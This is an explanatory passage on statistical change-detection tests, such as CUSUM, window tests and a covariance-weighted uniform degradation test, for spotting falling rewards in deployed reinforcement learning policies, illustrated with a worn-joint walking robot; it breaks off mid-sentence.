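# Statistical Tests for Detecting Performance Loss in Deployed Reinforcement Learning Policies When the Environment Drifts

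## What degrades, what is recorded and what a test must decide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which is designed to be high when the task goes well. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which the agent is trained to maximize. In applications that tolerate little risk, such as driving or insulin dosing, engineers train the policy, freeze it, test it and then deploy it. Greenberg describes this sequence in a plain-language account of the monitoring problem. The environment may still change after deployment. Statistical tests for degradation compare the policy's record in service with data from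 a period when it worked well, and they raise an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

### A walking robot with worn joints

For example, a legged robot might cross a warehouse using a policy trained in simulation. Each crossing is an episode of, say, 1,000 time steps, and each step earns a reward for forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. After some months the joints begin to wear. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) models this wear with a health value between 0 and 1 for each joint. The joint executes the commanded action multiplied by its health, so a knee at 0.6 delivers 60% of the commanded action. The wear therefore changes the transition kernel, which is the probability distribution of the next state given the current state and action.

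The losses can be large. Zhang and colleagues simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, with 1,840 combinations of weakened joints. On flat ground, a policy trained without wear had a mean return of 14.89, compared with 52.14 for a policy they trained to estimate each joint's health and compensate. The weakened robot could still walk, so much of the shortfall came from the frozen policy.

Nothing in this chain produces an error message. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that returns an action in the permitted range for any observation of the right format, whether the robot is working properly or limping. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the case of a robot that stalls in place or drifts off course because its policy's output has become constant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that systems facing unfamiliar data may perform badly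 yet report high confidence, and that safety checks relying on trained systems may also fail silently. A policy's own confidence is thus a poor guide to its performance, so a monitor needs an outside standard of comparison.

Wear is one form of environment drift. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) counts any change in the transition probabilities or rewards as drift. Greenberg's examples also include unfamiliar situations, such as a car entering a new geographic area. Degradation is narrower and means a fall in the fixed policy's expected return compared with its reference period. Drift does not always cause it. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) shortened the pole in Pendulum, a simulated task of keeping a pole upright, and the mean reward rose. A rise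 in the energy charge, by contrast, lowers the robot's return without changing its movements. Someone who monitors only the movements would miss that loss, and would also stop robots that are working well if every change in movement raised an alarm.

### What a monitor can record

Rewards are the most direct evidence of performance loss, because performance is measured by their sum. A simulator computes rewards at every step, but on a real machine they may depend on something no sensor measures, such as true forward speed. The monitor then has to work without rewards or use a substitute.

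States and actions are easier to obtain than rewards. Lee and Shim use only the sequence of visited states and identify randomness as the main obstacle. If both the policy and the environment were deterministic, a visit to a new state from the same starting point would prove that the dynamics had changed. When transitions are random, the same action in the same state can lead to different states, so one unusual trajectory is weak evidence of change. If the joints are worn, the action log contains the commands but not the motion the joints actually produced, which must be inferred from later observations. The true health of the joints cannot be observed in deployment.

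Outcome labels arrive later than the other data a monitor uses. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) studies robots that follow language instructions. Its monitor receives observations and actions as they occur, but the label (1 if the robot reaches a successful state within a fixed number of steps, 0 otherwise) exists only when the attempt is over. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) separates harmful shifts from benign ones by following a prediction model's error, which also requires true labels, though these may arrive late. If labels arrive a month late, a test that relies on them can do little to prevent a loss, although it can still confirm that one occurred.

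### Testing once and testing repeatedly

A hypothesis test assesses whether the data are grounds for rejecting a default claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is usually that the new episodes come from the same distribution as the reference data, and the alternative is that the expected reward has fallen. The test reduces the new data to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, not the probability that the robot is healthy. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below the significance level α, which is fixed in advance and equals the probability of a false alarm in that one test. (Greenberg and Mannor use "significance" for 1 − α.) Power is the probability of rejection when a given degradation is present, and a test is optimal if no other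 test with the same or a smaller α has greater power.

Suppose the robot's return averaged 50 in the reference period, with a standard deviation of 10 between episodes, and that 25 recent episodes average 46. If episodes are independent, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2, so 46 lies two standard deviations below the reference, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of about 0.023. At α = 0.05, the test rejects whenever the average falls below 46.7. If the true mean return has dropped to 45, this happens in about 80% of cases; if it has dropped only to 48, in about 26%. Failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the mean return has not dropped. With 100 episodes, the power against the smaller drop rises to about 64%, but the robot must make 75 more crossings at the lower return to provide them.

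Greenberg and Mannor distinguish two versions of the problem. In an individual test, a fixed policy runs in a new environment for a set number of steps, and the test decides once whether its rewards are lower than the reference. Such a test can be used to compare a first batch of real trials with simulation. In a sequential test, the policy keeps running, and the test checks repeatedly as data arrive for a drop in rewards that begins at an unknown time.

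Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of k independent checks has a false-alarm probability α, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^k, which is 64% for α = 0.05 and 20 checks. In one of their experiments, Greenberg and Mannor check 40 times per episode over 50 episodes, or 2,000 times. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, gives each check a level of α/k, here 0.000025. It keeps the overall probability at or below α whatever the dependence between checks, but successive checks share most of their data and tend to err together, so the correction is stricter than necessary and loses considerable power. Searching past data for the moment of change inflates errors in the same way. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, took thresholds that gave about 5% false positives at one prespecified moment and applied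 them to the largest value over all candidate moments. The error rate rose to between 30% and 51%.

### False alarms and delay

A sequential test therefore needs an error budget for the whole period of monitoring. Let T be the time of the first alarm, and let P∞ and E∞ stand for probability and expectation when no change ever occurs. One kind of budget limits the probability of a false alarm within a horizon of H episodes:

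P∞(T ≤ H) ≤ α.

Greenberg and Mannor use this form, with α = 5% per 50 episodes in their running task. The other kind sets a minimum for the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed:

E∞[T] ≥ γ.

"False-alarm rate" here means the probability in the first formula, but *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the reciprocal of the average run length.

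Song connects the two with a simple case. If independent checks each raise a false alarm with probability 1/γ, the mean wait for a false alarm is γ checks. With one check per episode and γ = 1,000, the probability of a false alarm is about 5% in the first 50 episodes and 63% in the first 1,000, and a false alarm is certain if the run never ends. Such a procedure therefore cannot meet a still stricter limit, which bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

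The conversion holds only when false alarms come at a steady rate. A constraint on average run length limits only the mean, so it permits false alarms to bunch at the start, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. A detector that raises a false alarm at episode 1 half the time and at episode 1,999 the other half has an average run length of 1,000, but it would be unacceptable in practice. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports the statistician Alexander Tartakovsky's argument that surveillance often needs a more local criterion, which keeps the probability of a false alarm within the next m observations, given none so far, below α wherever the window starts.

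Detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, must be weighed against the false-alarm budget. Because the time of the change is unknown, theorists usually measure delay in the worst case. Pollak's measure, as Xie and colleagues describe it, is the mean delay given that no alarm came before the change, taken at the change time that makes this mean largest. Lorden's measure also assumes the least favourable data before the change, so it is never smaller. Mean delay may matter little for a robot that will fall over within ten episodes. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead scores a detector by its probability of raising an alarm within a set window after the change.

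Xie and colleagues show the trade-off on a simulated sequence. The observations are normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. They run a CUSUM test, which adds up evidence of a change and sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. With the threshold at 1 it would come sooner after a change, but on this sequence the test has already raised a false alarm at observation 112. (These figures come from a single sequence, so they show the direction of the trade and not its typical size.)

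There is also a limit that no test can beat. For independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, Xie and colleagues give the smallest achievable worst-case mean delay, when false alarms are rare, as approximately

log(γ) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the old. For a normal variable whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Raising the average run length from 1,000 to 10,000 thus lengthens the delay by only a third, while halving the size of the loss quadruples it. Under this criterion, rarer false alarms are fairly cheap and small losses are expensive to find. Budgets on the probability of a false alarm tend to cost more: *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that they often bring a longer delay.

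### Why rewards are not textbook data

Most of these formulas assume that observations are independent and identically distributed. Rewards within an episode are neither, as Greenberg and Mannor's measurements show in HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-dimensional runner must run as fast as possible. They recorded a fixed policy over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and averaged the rewards over intervals of 25 steps. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. The correlation depended on where the two rewards fell in the episode as well as the gap between them, so it can't be described as a function of time lag alone. The variance also kept changing until the end of the episode.

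Correlation between rewards can make a test unreliable by changing the variance of their average. For n rewards, that variance is the sum of all their pairwise covariances divided by n², which simplifies to σ²/n when the rewards are uncorrelated and share the variance σ². If neighbouring rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long average is about three times σ²/n. A one-sided test that assumes σ²/n, with a nominal level of 5%, then raises false alarms about 17% of the time.

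Resampling has the same problem if it breaks up the sequence. Song generated 1,000 sequences of this type, each with 120 observations and no change, and calibrated a CUSUM-type scan by shuffling individual observations. The nominal 5% test falsely detected a change in 488 of them. Shuffling blocks of 20 observations reduced the error rate to 4.5%, but the test then detected a shift of 0.85 standard deviations only 22% of the time, because there were only six blocks to rearrange. The correlation in Song's sequences falls to about 3% after five steps, whereas in HalfCheetah it persists for hundreds of steps.

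The dependence on the time step causes a separate difficulty. A robot that starts from rest earns little in its first steps, so a test that compares those steps with the average of whole reference episodes will flag every start as a fault. The variance also differs between steps. In Pendulum it is up to five orders of magnitude larger at some steps than at others, so the noisiest steps dominate a plain average and hide a steady loss in the less noisy ones. Greenberg and Mannor's tests weight the steps to recover that loss.

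Finally, episodes differ among themselves. They begin from different initial states and contain different random events, so even a healthy robot has good and bad crossings. Greenberg and Mannor treat each episode as one draw of a vector of T rewards, which can have a different mean at every step and any pattern of correlation between steps. They assume only that the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution. For a system that runs continuously and never resets, they suggest that records from other copies of the system could supply the reference episodes. This assumption is much weaker than independence between steps, but it can still fail. If the warehouse floor is wet all afternoon, the afternoon's crossings will all be poor, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence of a fault in the joints.

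One could also apply a textbook test to the returns of whole episodes. This avoids the problems that arise within an episode, but it means waiting for each episode to end. Greenberg and Mannor observe that operators often need to learn of a change within tens of episodes, and of a critical failure before the first episode ends.

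## Cumulative-sum and window tests on the reward stream

In the 1920s the statistician Walter Shewhart introduced charts that computed a statistic from each sample of a factory's output and compared it with a control limit, as Wang and Xie (2022) recount in *Sequential change-point detection*. The same charts can monitor a policy if the return of each episode takes the place of the factory's measurement. Let Rᵢ be the return of the i-th episode after deployment, and let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the reference data. The standardised return is

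yᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ₀) / σ₀.

Before any change, yᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the mean return falls by δ standard deviations, yᵢ has mean −δ. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume independent, normally distributed returns.

### The one-sided CUSUM

A CUSUM test for a falling mean keeps a single number C, which starts at zero. After each episode the monitor updates it to

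Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

and raises an alarm if Cᵢ exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k is an allowance: an episode adds to the sum only if its return lies more than k standard deviations below the reference mean. For the warehouse robot, with a reference mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and k = 0.5, returns of 38, 44, 52 and 35 take the sum to 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 1.1. In normal operation the sum tends to shrink by k per episode and keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good episodes would build up a credit that a later fall would first have to use up.

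A quality-control text, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, sets k to half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly. For a fall of one standard deviation (from 50 to 40 for the robot), this gives k = 0.5. After the fall, each episode adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum on average, so with h = 5 the alarm should come after about ten episodes. The software company SAS publishes a table of expected times to an alarm that allows a check. Some of its rows for the one-sided chart are:

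| k | h | No fall | Fall of 0.25 | Fall of 0.5 | Fall of 1 | Fall of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 335.37 | 77.08 | 26.68 | 8.38 | 3.34 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 930.89 | 141.69 | 38.01 | 10.38 | 4.01 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2553.11 | 250.80 | 51.34 | 12.37 | 4.68 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2071.51 | 124.66 | 36.71 | 14.06 | 6.36 |

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average run length is about 930 episodes and the delay for a fall of one standard deviation is 10.4 episodes. The delays in the table apply to a fall that is present from the first episode, when the sum is zero. Wang and Xie prove that this is the worst case on Pollak's measure, because a sum already above zero needs a smaller increase to reach h.

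A smaller allowance k detects small losses sooner but large ones later. The last two rows have similar average run lengths, but the chart with k = 0.25 detects a fall of half a standard deviation in 37 episodes instead of 51, and a fall of a full standard deviation in 14 instead of 12. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, where they applied the same recursion to the daily income of a simulated warehouse. They used rewards because a CUSUM on transition likelihoods requires the transition kernels before and after the change. When mean demand fell from 4 items a day to 1.8, the mean detection delay was 228 days with an allowance of 0.92 standard deviations and 53 days with 0.7, with false alarms just under 1% in both cases. After a fall, the sum grows on average by the size of the fall minus the allowance at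 each step, so it rises very slowly when the two are close.

An error in the reference mean has the same effect as a small permanent shift. With 16 reference episodes, the standard error of μ₀ is 0.25 standard deviations, so the estimate will be too high by at least that much about one time in six. A healthy policy then appears to have lost at least 0.25 standard deviations, and its average run length drops from 930 episodes to 142 or fewer, as shown in the table.

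CUSUM is best suited to an abrupt, lasting fall, but it can also detect a gradual one. Suppose the mean return declines by 0.01 standard deviations per episode. Without noise, the sum begins to rise after 50 episodes, when the fall passes k = 0.5, and reaches 5 about 32 episodes later. By then the mean return has fallen by 0.8 standard deviations.

### Why the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length

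E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 as a likelihood-ratio test. Let f₀ and f₁ be the probability densities of an observation before and after the change. The log-likelihood ratio zᵢ = log(f₁(yᵢ)/f₀(yᵢ)) is positive when the observation fits the changed distribution better. Since the time of the change is unknown, Page's statistic is the largest sum of z over all possible starting points up to the present. Each new observation adds the same amount to every one of these sums, so one running number is enough:

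Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ).

If returns are normal and their mean falls by δ standard deviations, then zᵢ = δ(−yᵢ − δ/2). The chart with k = δ/2 is therefore Page's test, and the two sums are identical when δ = 1.

Wang and Xie derive the delay law from this form. Let b be the threshold for S. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ has an expected value of 1, and so does a product of independent ratios. A sum of z that starts at zero reaches b only if the corresponding product reaches e^b. Because the product is non-negative and has a mean of 1, the probability that it reaches e^b is at most e^(−b). Each climb from zero thus has at most this chance of a false alarm and lasts at least one episode, so the average run length is at least e^b. Setting b = log γ therefore guarantees an average run length of at least γ. After the change, z averages D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so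 the sum needs about b/D = log(γ)/D episodes to reach the threshold, which matches the limit in the previous section.

SAS's figures follow this pattern. A fall of one standard deviation has D = 0.5, so raising h by one should multiply the average run length by e ≈ 2.72 and add 1/D = 2 episodes to the delay. In the table, raising h from 4 to 5 multiplies the run length by 2.78, and raising it from 5 to 6 multiplies it by 2.74. Each step adds 2.0 episodes to the delay. For a run length of 931, however, the formula overestimates the delay, giving 13.7 episodes against 10.4 in the table, because it ignores the constant factor by which the true run length exceeds e^b.

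Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay exceeds the minimum for its average run length by at most a fraction that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM's delay, by Lorden's measure, is exactly the minimum. Both results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, and monitored policies rarely meet these conditions. Suppose a healthy robot trips once in 200 crossings, and its return on that crossing is five standard deviations below its mean. The trip adds 4.5 to the sum, which causes a false alarm if the sum is already above 0.5. The published run lengths do not apply to such returns.

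### Shiryaev–Roberts and Page–Hinkley

The Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, where CUSUM takes the largest. Its statistic Q starts at zero and follows

Qᵢ = (1 + Qᵢ₋₁) · exp(zᵢ),

with an alarm when Q reaches a threshold A. The user must choose A and, through z, the size of the fall. The test is easy to calibrate. When nothing has changed, exp(zᵢ) has mean 1, so Q grows by exactly one per episode on average. The mean of Q at the alarm therefore equals the mean time to the alarm, and since Q is then at least A, the average run length is at least A. (E-detectors extend this argument to cases without a fully specified likelihood.)

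*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reviews results for independent data. CUSUM has the shorter detection delay by Pollak's measure. Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal when the change comes long after monitoring begins, as when a robot's joints wear out over months. In the paper's own simulations, which used correlated data, CUSUM was slightly better throughout by Pollak's measure. Both tests suit abrupt, lasting falls in reward, and assuming the wrong size of fall is likely to matter more than the choice of test.

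The Page–Hinkley test, common in software for data streams, replaces the reference mean with the mean R̄ᵢ of all returns so far. It accumulates

mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ + (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ + d)

and raises an alarm when m has dropped more than λ below its highest value. If R̄ᵢ were fixed at μ₀, this would be the one-sided CUSUM with d = kσ₀ and λ = hσ₀. The running mean removes the need for reference data, but it also absorbs part of the loss. If the return falls after 20 monitored episodes, the mean has moved halfway to the new level 20 episodes later. After 500 healthy episodes it would have moved only 4% of the way. Page–Hinkley is therefore suited to an abrupt fall after a long stable period. A decline that begins on the first day of deployment pulls the running mean down with it, so the test registers only about half of the loss.

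### Tests that compare windows

A rolling-window test averages the last w standardised returns and raises an alarm when the average falls below −c/√w, where the user chooses w and c. With w = 1, an alarm at 3.07 standard deviations below the mean gives an average run length of about 930 episodes, the same as the CUSUM example. This single-episode chart needs 52 episodes on average to detect a fall of one standard deviation, five times as many as CUSUM. For a fall of four standard deviations, it needs 1.2 episodes and CUSUM needs 2.0. Short windows therefore detect sudden, severe failures quickly, but small losses require long windows.

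Wang and Xie explain that a fixed-window test lacks CUSUM's optimality because it does not search over the possible times of the change. Some windowed tests are optimal under a different criterion, the probability of detection within a set time. For a related test that does search within its window, Wang and Xie give a minimum window length of log(γ)/D. With γ = 1,000, that is 14 episodes for a fall of one standard deviation and 55 for a fall of half a standard deviation. The choice of baseline matters when drift is gradual, because an average compared with fixed reference data will eventually cross the threshold, whereas two adjacent windows decline together and may never differ enough to cross it.

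Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed ADWIN, in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, so that the user need not guess the time scale of the change. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Add the newest value to a window of n values.
2. For every split of the window into n₀ older and n₁ newer values, compare the two averages.
3. If they differ by more than ε, discard the older part and report a change; otherwise let the window grow.

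For independent values between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/α) / 2m), where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁).

ADWIN's main setting, α, is an upper limit on the probability of a false cut at any one step when the mean reward is constant. It does not limit that probability over a whole deployment. ADWIN can detect both abrupt and gradual changes, but it also reacts to improvements, so a monitor for degradation must check whether the mean fell.

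Because the bound holds for any distribution on the interval, the test is slow to detect a drop. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so that a fall of one standard deviation is 0.1 after rescaling. With 1,000 healthy episodes in the window and α = 0.05, the difference between the averages exceeds ε only after roughly 1,600 episodes at the lower level. A threshold that uses the observed variance needs far fewer episodes, but still several times the ten that CUSUM needs.

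All these tests detect changes in the mean. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also detect a change of shape. For each value x, it computes the fraction of returns at or below x in an older and a newer sample, and its statistic K is the largest difference between the two fractions. Suppose the robot's returns are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, then change to 40 and 60 in equal numbers. The mean and standard deviation stay the same, so a test of the mean cannot detect the change, but K approaches 0.34 in large samples. For a fall of one standard deviation with no change of shape, it approaches 0.38. The test assumes independent observations from continuous distributions, and the user must set the two sample sizes and the significance level. Like ADWIN, it does not distinguish a loss from an improvement without a further check. It may also raise an alarm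 when the shape changes but the expected return does not.

### Correlation between episodes

Returns from separate episodes can still be correlated, for example when the warehouse floor is wet all afternoon. In a first-order autoregressive model, each standardised return equals φ times the previous one plus independent noise. The variance of the average of many returns is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times its value for independent returns, so φ = 0.5 gives the factor of three from the previous section.

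This makes CUSUM's false alarms much more frequent. The average run length grows approximately as exp(2kh/s²), where s² is the long-run variance, which is 1 for independent standardised returns and 3 in this example. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the exponent drops from 5 to 5/3. Allowing for smaller terms, the average run length falls roughly tenfold, from 930 episodes to around 100. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite several case studies in which charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions on autoregressive data.

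One remedy, called whitening, is to run the test on the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − φyᵢ₋₁, which are independent if the model is right. Moustakides showed that when only the mean changes, a CUSUM on the residuals is again optimal in Lorden's sense. Polunchenko and Raghavan conclude that correlation is then irrelevant, but they measure the change by the constant term of the autoregression, which falls by only 1 − φ times the fall in the mean return. With φ = 0.5, a fall of one standard deviation in the returns becomes a fall of 0.58 standard deviations in the residuals, and D drops from 1/2 to 1/6. For the same average run length, the delay is then over 20 episodes instead of 10, according to a standard approximation that reproduces both of SAS's figures for h = 5 to within 1%. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also reports that CUSUM has difficulty detecting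 level shifts when the data are positively correlated. If the value used for φ is too low, some correlation remains in the residuals and false alarms stay too frequent.

Another remedy is batching. Using the return of a whole episode already batches the rewards within it, and if returns are still correlated, the monitor can average them over several episodes. With φ = 0.5, the correlation between neighbouring five-episode averages is 0.17. However, the test can then raise an alarm only once every five episodes, so a robot that fails in the first episode of a batch will run four more before the monitor checks.

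### A trial on the returns of cooperating agents

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested window methods on a simulated two-agent task. A speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, which a listener uses to move towards the matching landmark. Both receive the same reward, based on the listener's distance from the goal. The agents kept learning throughout, so the returns did not come from a fixed policy. Each run had 40,000 episodes of 25 steps. At episode 20,000, the researchers either changed the landmark colours or made the landmark farthest from the original goal the new target. They ran each scenario three times.

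Their detector, KSWIN, applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window of 25 values. It compares the latest m = 10 with a sample of the earlier ones and raises an alarm when K exceeds √(−ln α / m), which is 0.92 for their α of 0.0002. They fed it three versions of the return: the raw values, an eight-episode moving average, and a measure of how sharply that average was changing. The last version, which they call Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), computes

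Vᵢ = β(R̄ᵢ − R̄ᵢ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vᵢ₋₁,

where R̄ᵢ is now the moving average and β = 2/3. The results, averaged over the runs, were:

| Change | Input to KSWIN | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeat alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target | Raw return | 18,424 (1 run of 3) | 0 | 0 |
| New target | Moving average | 103.7 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| New target | PPR | 250.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
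| New colours | Raw return | 4,178 (1 run of 3) | 0.3 | 0 |
| New colours | Moving average | 52.0 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
| New colours | PPR | 261.7 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

The raw returns produced few alarms because the threshold is so high. For K to exceed 0.92, the ten latest returns must lie above, or below, nearly every return in the earlier sample. A moderate shift in noisy returns rarely separates the two samples that completely.

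The moving average had the opposite problem. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so smoothing creates serial correlation, which violates an assumption of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The detector raised an alarm about once every 67 episodes before the change and at nearly the same rate afterwards. The delays of 52 and 104 episodes are therefore about what one would expect if the alarms were unrelated to the change.

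PPR raised far fewer alarms, and Saberi Khomami and Vassileva consider it the best balance of speed and stability. Before the new target appeared, it raised about one alarm every 1,900 episodes, so the probability of a chance alarm within 250 episodes is only about one in eight. But the evidence is thin, and the sensitivity analysis used the same three runs as the colour-change results. The detection delay rose from 262 episodes to 674 with a five-episode average and to 1,100 with a ten-episode average. With β = 1, the detector missed the change in all three runs.

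The long delays also limit what the trial implies for a fixed policy. KSWIN's 25 values of V depend on roughly the last 40 episodes, so an alarm 250 episodes after the change cannot come from comparing returns before and after it. The detector was probably responding to later swings in the returns as the agents relearned the task. A fixed policy does not relearn, so its returns may settle at a lower level after an abrupt change. Once the window has filled with these lower returns, KSWIN has no difference left to detect, whereas a CUSUM with a fixed reference mean keeps accumulating evidence as long as the loss exceeds its allowance.

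## Tests that use the correlation of rewards within an episode

A monitor that keeps only the return of each episode cannot distinguish an episode that lost a little reward at every step from one that lost the same total at a single step. Greenberg and Mannor keep the whole sequence of rewards, writing an episode of T steps as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_T). They use the reference data to estimate the vector's mean μ₀, which has one entry per step, and its covariance matrix Σ₀. Entry (i, j) of Σ₀ is the covariance between the rewards at steps i and j, so the diagonal holds the variance of each step's reward.

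The method assumes that episodes are independent, which reduces monitoring a dependent sequence of rewards to the familiar problem of detecting a shift in the mean of independent vectors. It needs episodes of a fixed length and works best when a given step corresponds to much the same situation in every episode. If the robot reaches a ramp at step 300 on one crossing and at step 500 on the next, the estimates spread the ramp's effect over both steps.

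### Deriving the weights from the likelihood ratio

Suppose that the rewards of an episode are jointly normal, and that a change lowers the mean reward at every step by the same amount ε but leaves the covariances as they were. Greenberg and Mannor call this uniform degradation. The density of a normal vector with mean m is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − m)).

Before the change m = μ₀, and after it m = μ₀ − ε𝟏, where 𝟏 is a vector of T ones. In the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

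log(f_ε(x) / f₀(x)) = −ε 𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀) − (ε²/2) 𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹𝟏.

The last term contains no data. The rewards enter only through

s = 𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹x,

a weighted sum in which the weight of each step is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. The lower s is, the stronger the evidence of a fall. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of hypothesis testing, the most powerful test with a given false-alarm probability rejects when the likelihood ratio is large, and here that means when s is small. The weights do not contain ε, so the same test is best for every size of fall. Since the episodes are independent, their log ratios add, and the statistic for several episodes is the sum of their values of s. This is the uniform degradation test, or UDT.

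If the steps are uncorrelated, each step's weight is one divided by its variance. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) explain in the slides for their conference talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*, that steps with small variance are more informative. For example, if an episode has two steps with variances of 1 and 100, their weights are 1 and 0.01.

A correlation of 0.5 between the two rewards changes the weights to 1.27 and −0.05. The noisy reward has a negative weight because it shares some noise with the quiet one, so subtracting a little of the noisy reward cancels part of that noise. This helps if both steps lose the same amount, but a loss confined to the noisy step would raise the statistic.

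The test can also use an unfinished episode. After τ steps of the current episode, the test inverts only the upper-left τ × τ block of Σ₀ and uses the row sums of that inverse as the weights. It can therefore raise an alarm before the first episode ends.

### Power with and without normal rewards

If the rewards are normal, the reference mean and covariance are known exactly, and the fall is uniform, no test has greater power than UDT, however few steps the monitor has recorded. Because real rewards are rarely normal, and those in their own simulations clearly were not, Greenberg and Mannor prove a weaker result that needs only independent, identically distributed episodes. Over many episodes, the central limit theorem makes both the plain mean and s approximately normal, so the power of each test depends only on the mean and variance of its statistic.

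Suppose the test looks at K episodes, and the mean reward at every step has fallen by ε/√K. (The fall has to shrink as K grows, because otherwise both tests would reach 100% power and there would be nothing to compare.) Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and q its α-quantile, which is −1.645 for α = 5%. As K grows, the power approaches

- Φ(q + εT / √(𝟏ᵀΣ₀𝟏)) for the plain mean;
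- Φ(q + ε√(𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹𝟏)) for UDT.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the second value is never smaller than the first. So even without normality, UDT detects a uniform fall at least as well as the plain mean does, though some other test may do better. The theorem's guarantee depends on the number of episodes in the window, not the length of deployment, and it does not cover the windows in the experiments that held only three complete episodes.

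The advantage of UDT depends on a single number, the gain G, defined by

G² = (𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹𝟏)(𝟏ᵀΣ₀𝟏) / T².

If a fall in rewards shifts the plain mean by y standard deviations, it shifts the UDT statistic by G·y standard deviations. Since y grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the plain mean needs G² times as many episodes to match UDT's power.

In the uncorrelated two-step example, 𝟏ᵀΣ₀𝟏 = 101 and 𝟏ᵀΣ₀⁻¹𝟏 = 1.01, so G² = 101 × 1.01 / 4 ≈ 25.5. Take ε = 2, which corresponds to a fall of 0.4 per step over 25 episodes. At a 5% level, the limits are:

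- plain mean: Φ(−1.645 + 4/√101) = Φ(−1.247) ≈ 11%;
- UDT: Φ(−1.645 + 2√1.01) = Φ(0.365) ≈ 64%.

The plain mean would need about 640 episodes to reach 64% power. A test that left out the noisy step would also have 64% power, so the plain mean loses most of its power by including that step at full weight. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before averaging, a common remedy, gives 46% power. With this scaling, the noisy step still has ten times the weight it has in UDT.

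Greenberg and Mannor also express the gain through the eigenvalues λᵢ of Σ₀, which are the variances of the rewards along the matrix's principal directions:

G² = 1 + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ)².

They state that the coefficients wᵢⱼ are always positive, but a coefficient can be zero, so unequal eigenvalues do not always bring a gain. With two steps of equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.5 and 0.5, yet G = 1 because symmetry gives both steps the same weight. The gain disappears whenever all the rows of Σ₀ have the same sum. Correlation within episodes therefore does not make the weighted test worthwhile unless some steps are also more informative than others.

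### When some rewards rise and others fall

The weights that make UDT powerful against a uniform fall can make it useless against an uneven one. Return to the uncorrelated two-step episode, and suppose that the mean reward of the noisy step falls by 20 while that of the quiet step rises by 0.5. A worn robot might behave like this if its weakened joints used slightly less energy on level ground but then failed to clear a bump. The return falls by 19.5, nearly two of its standard deviations. The UDT statistic changes by

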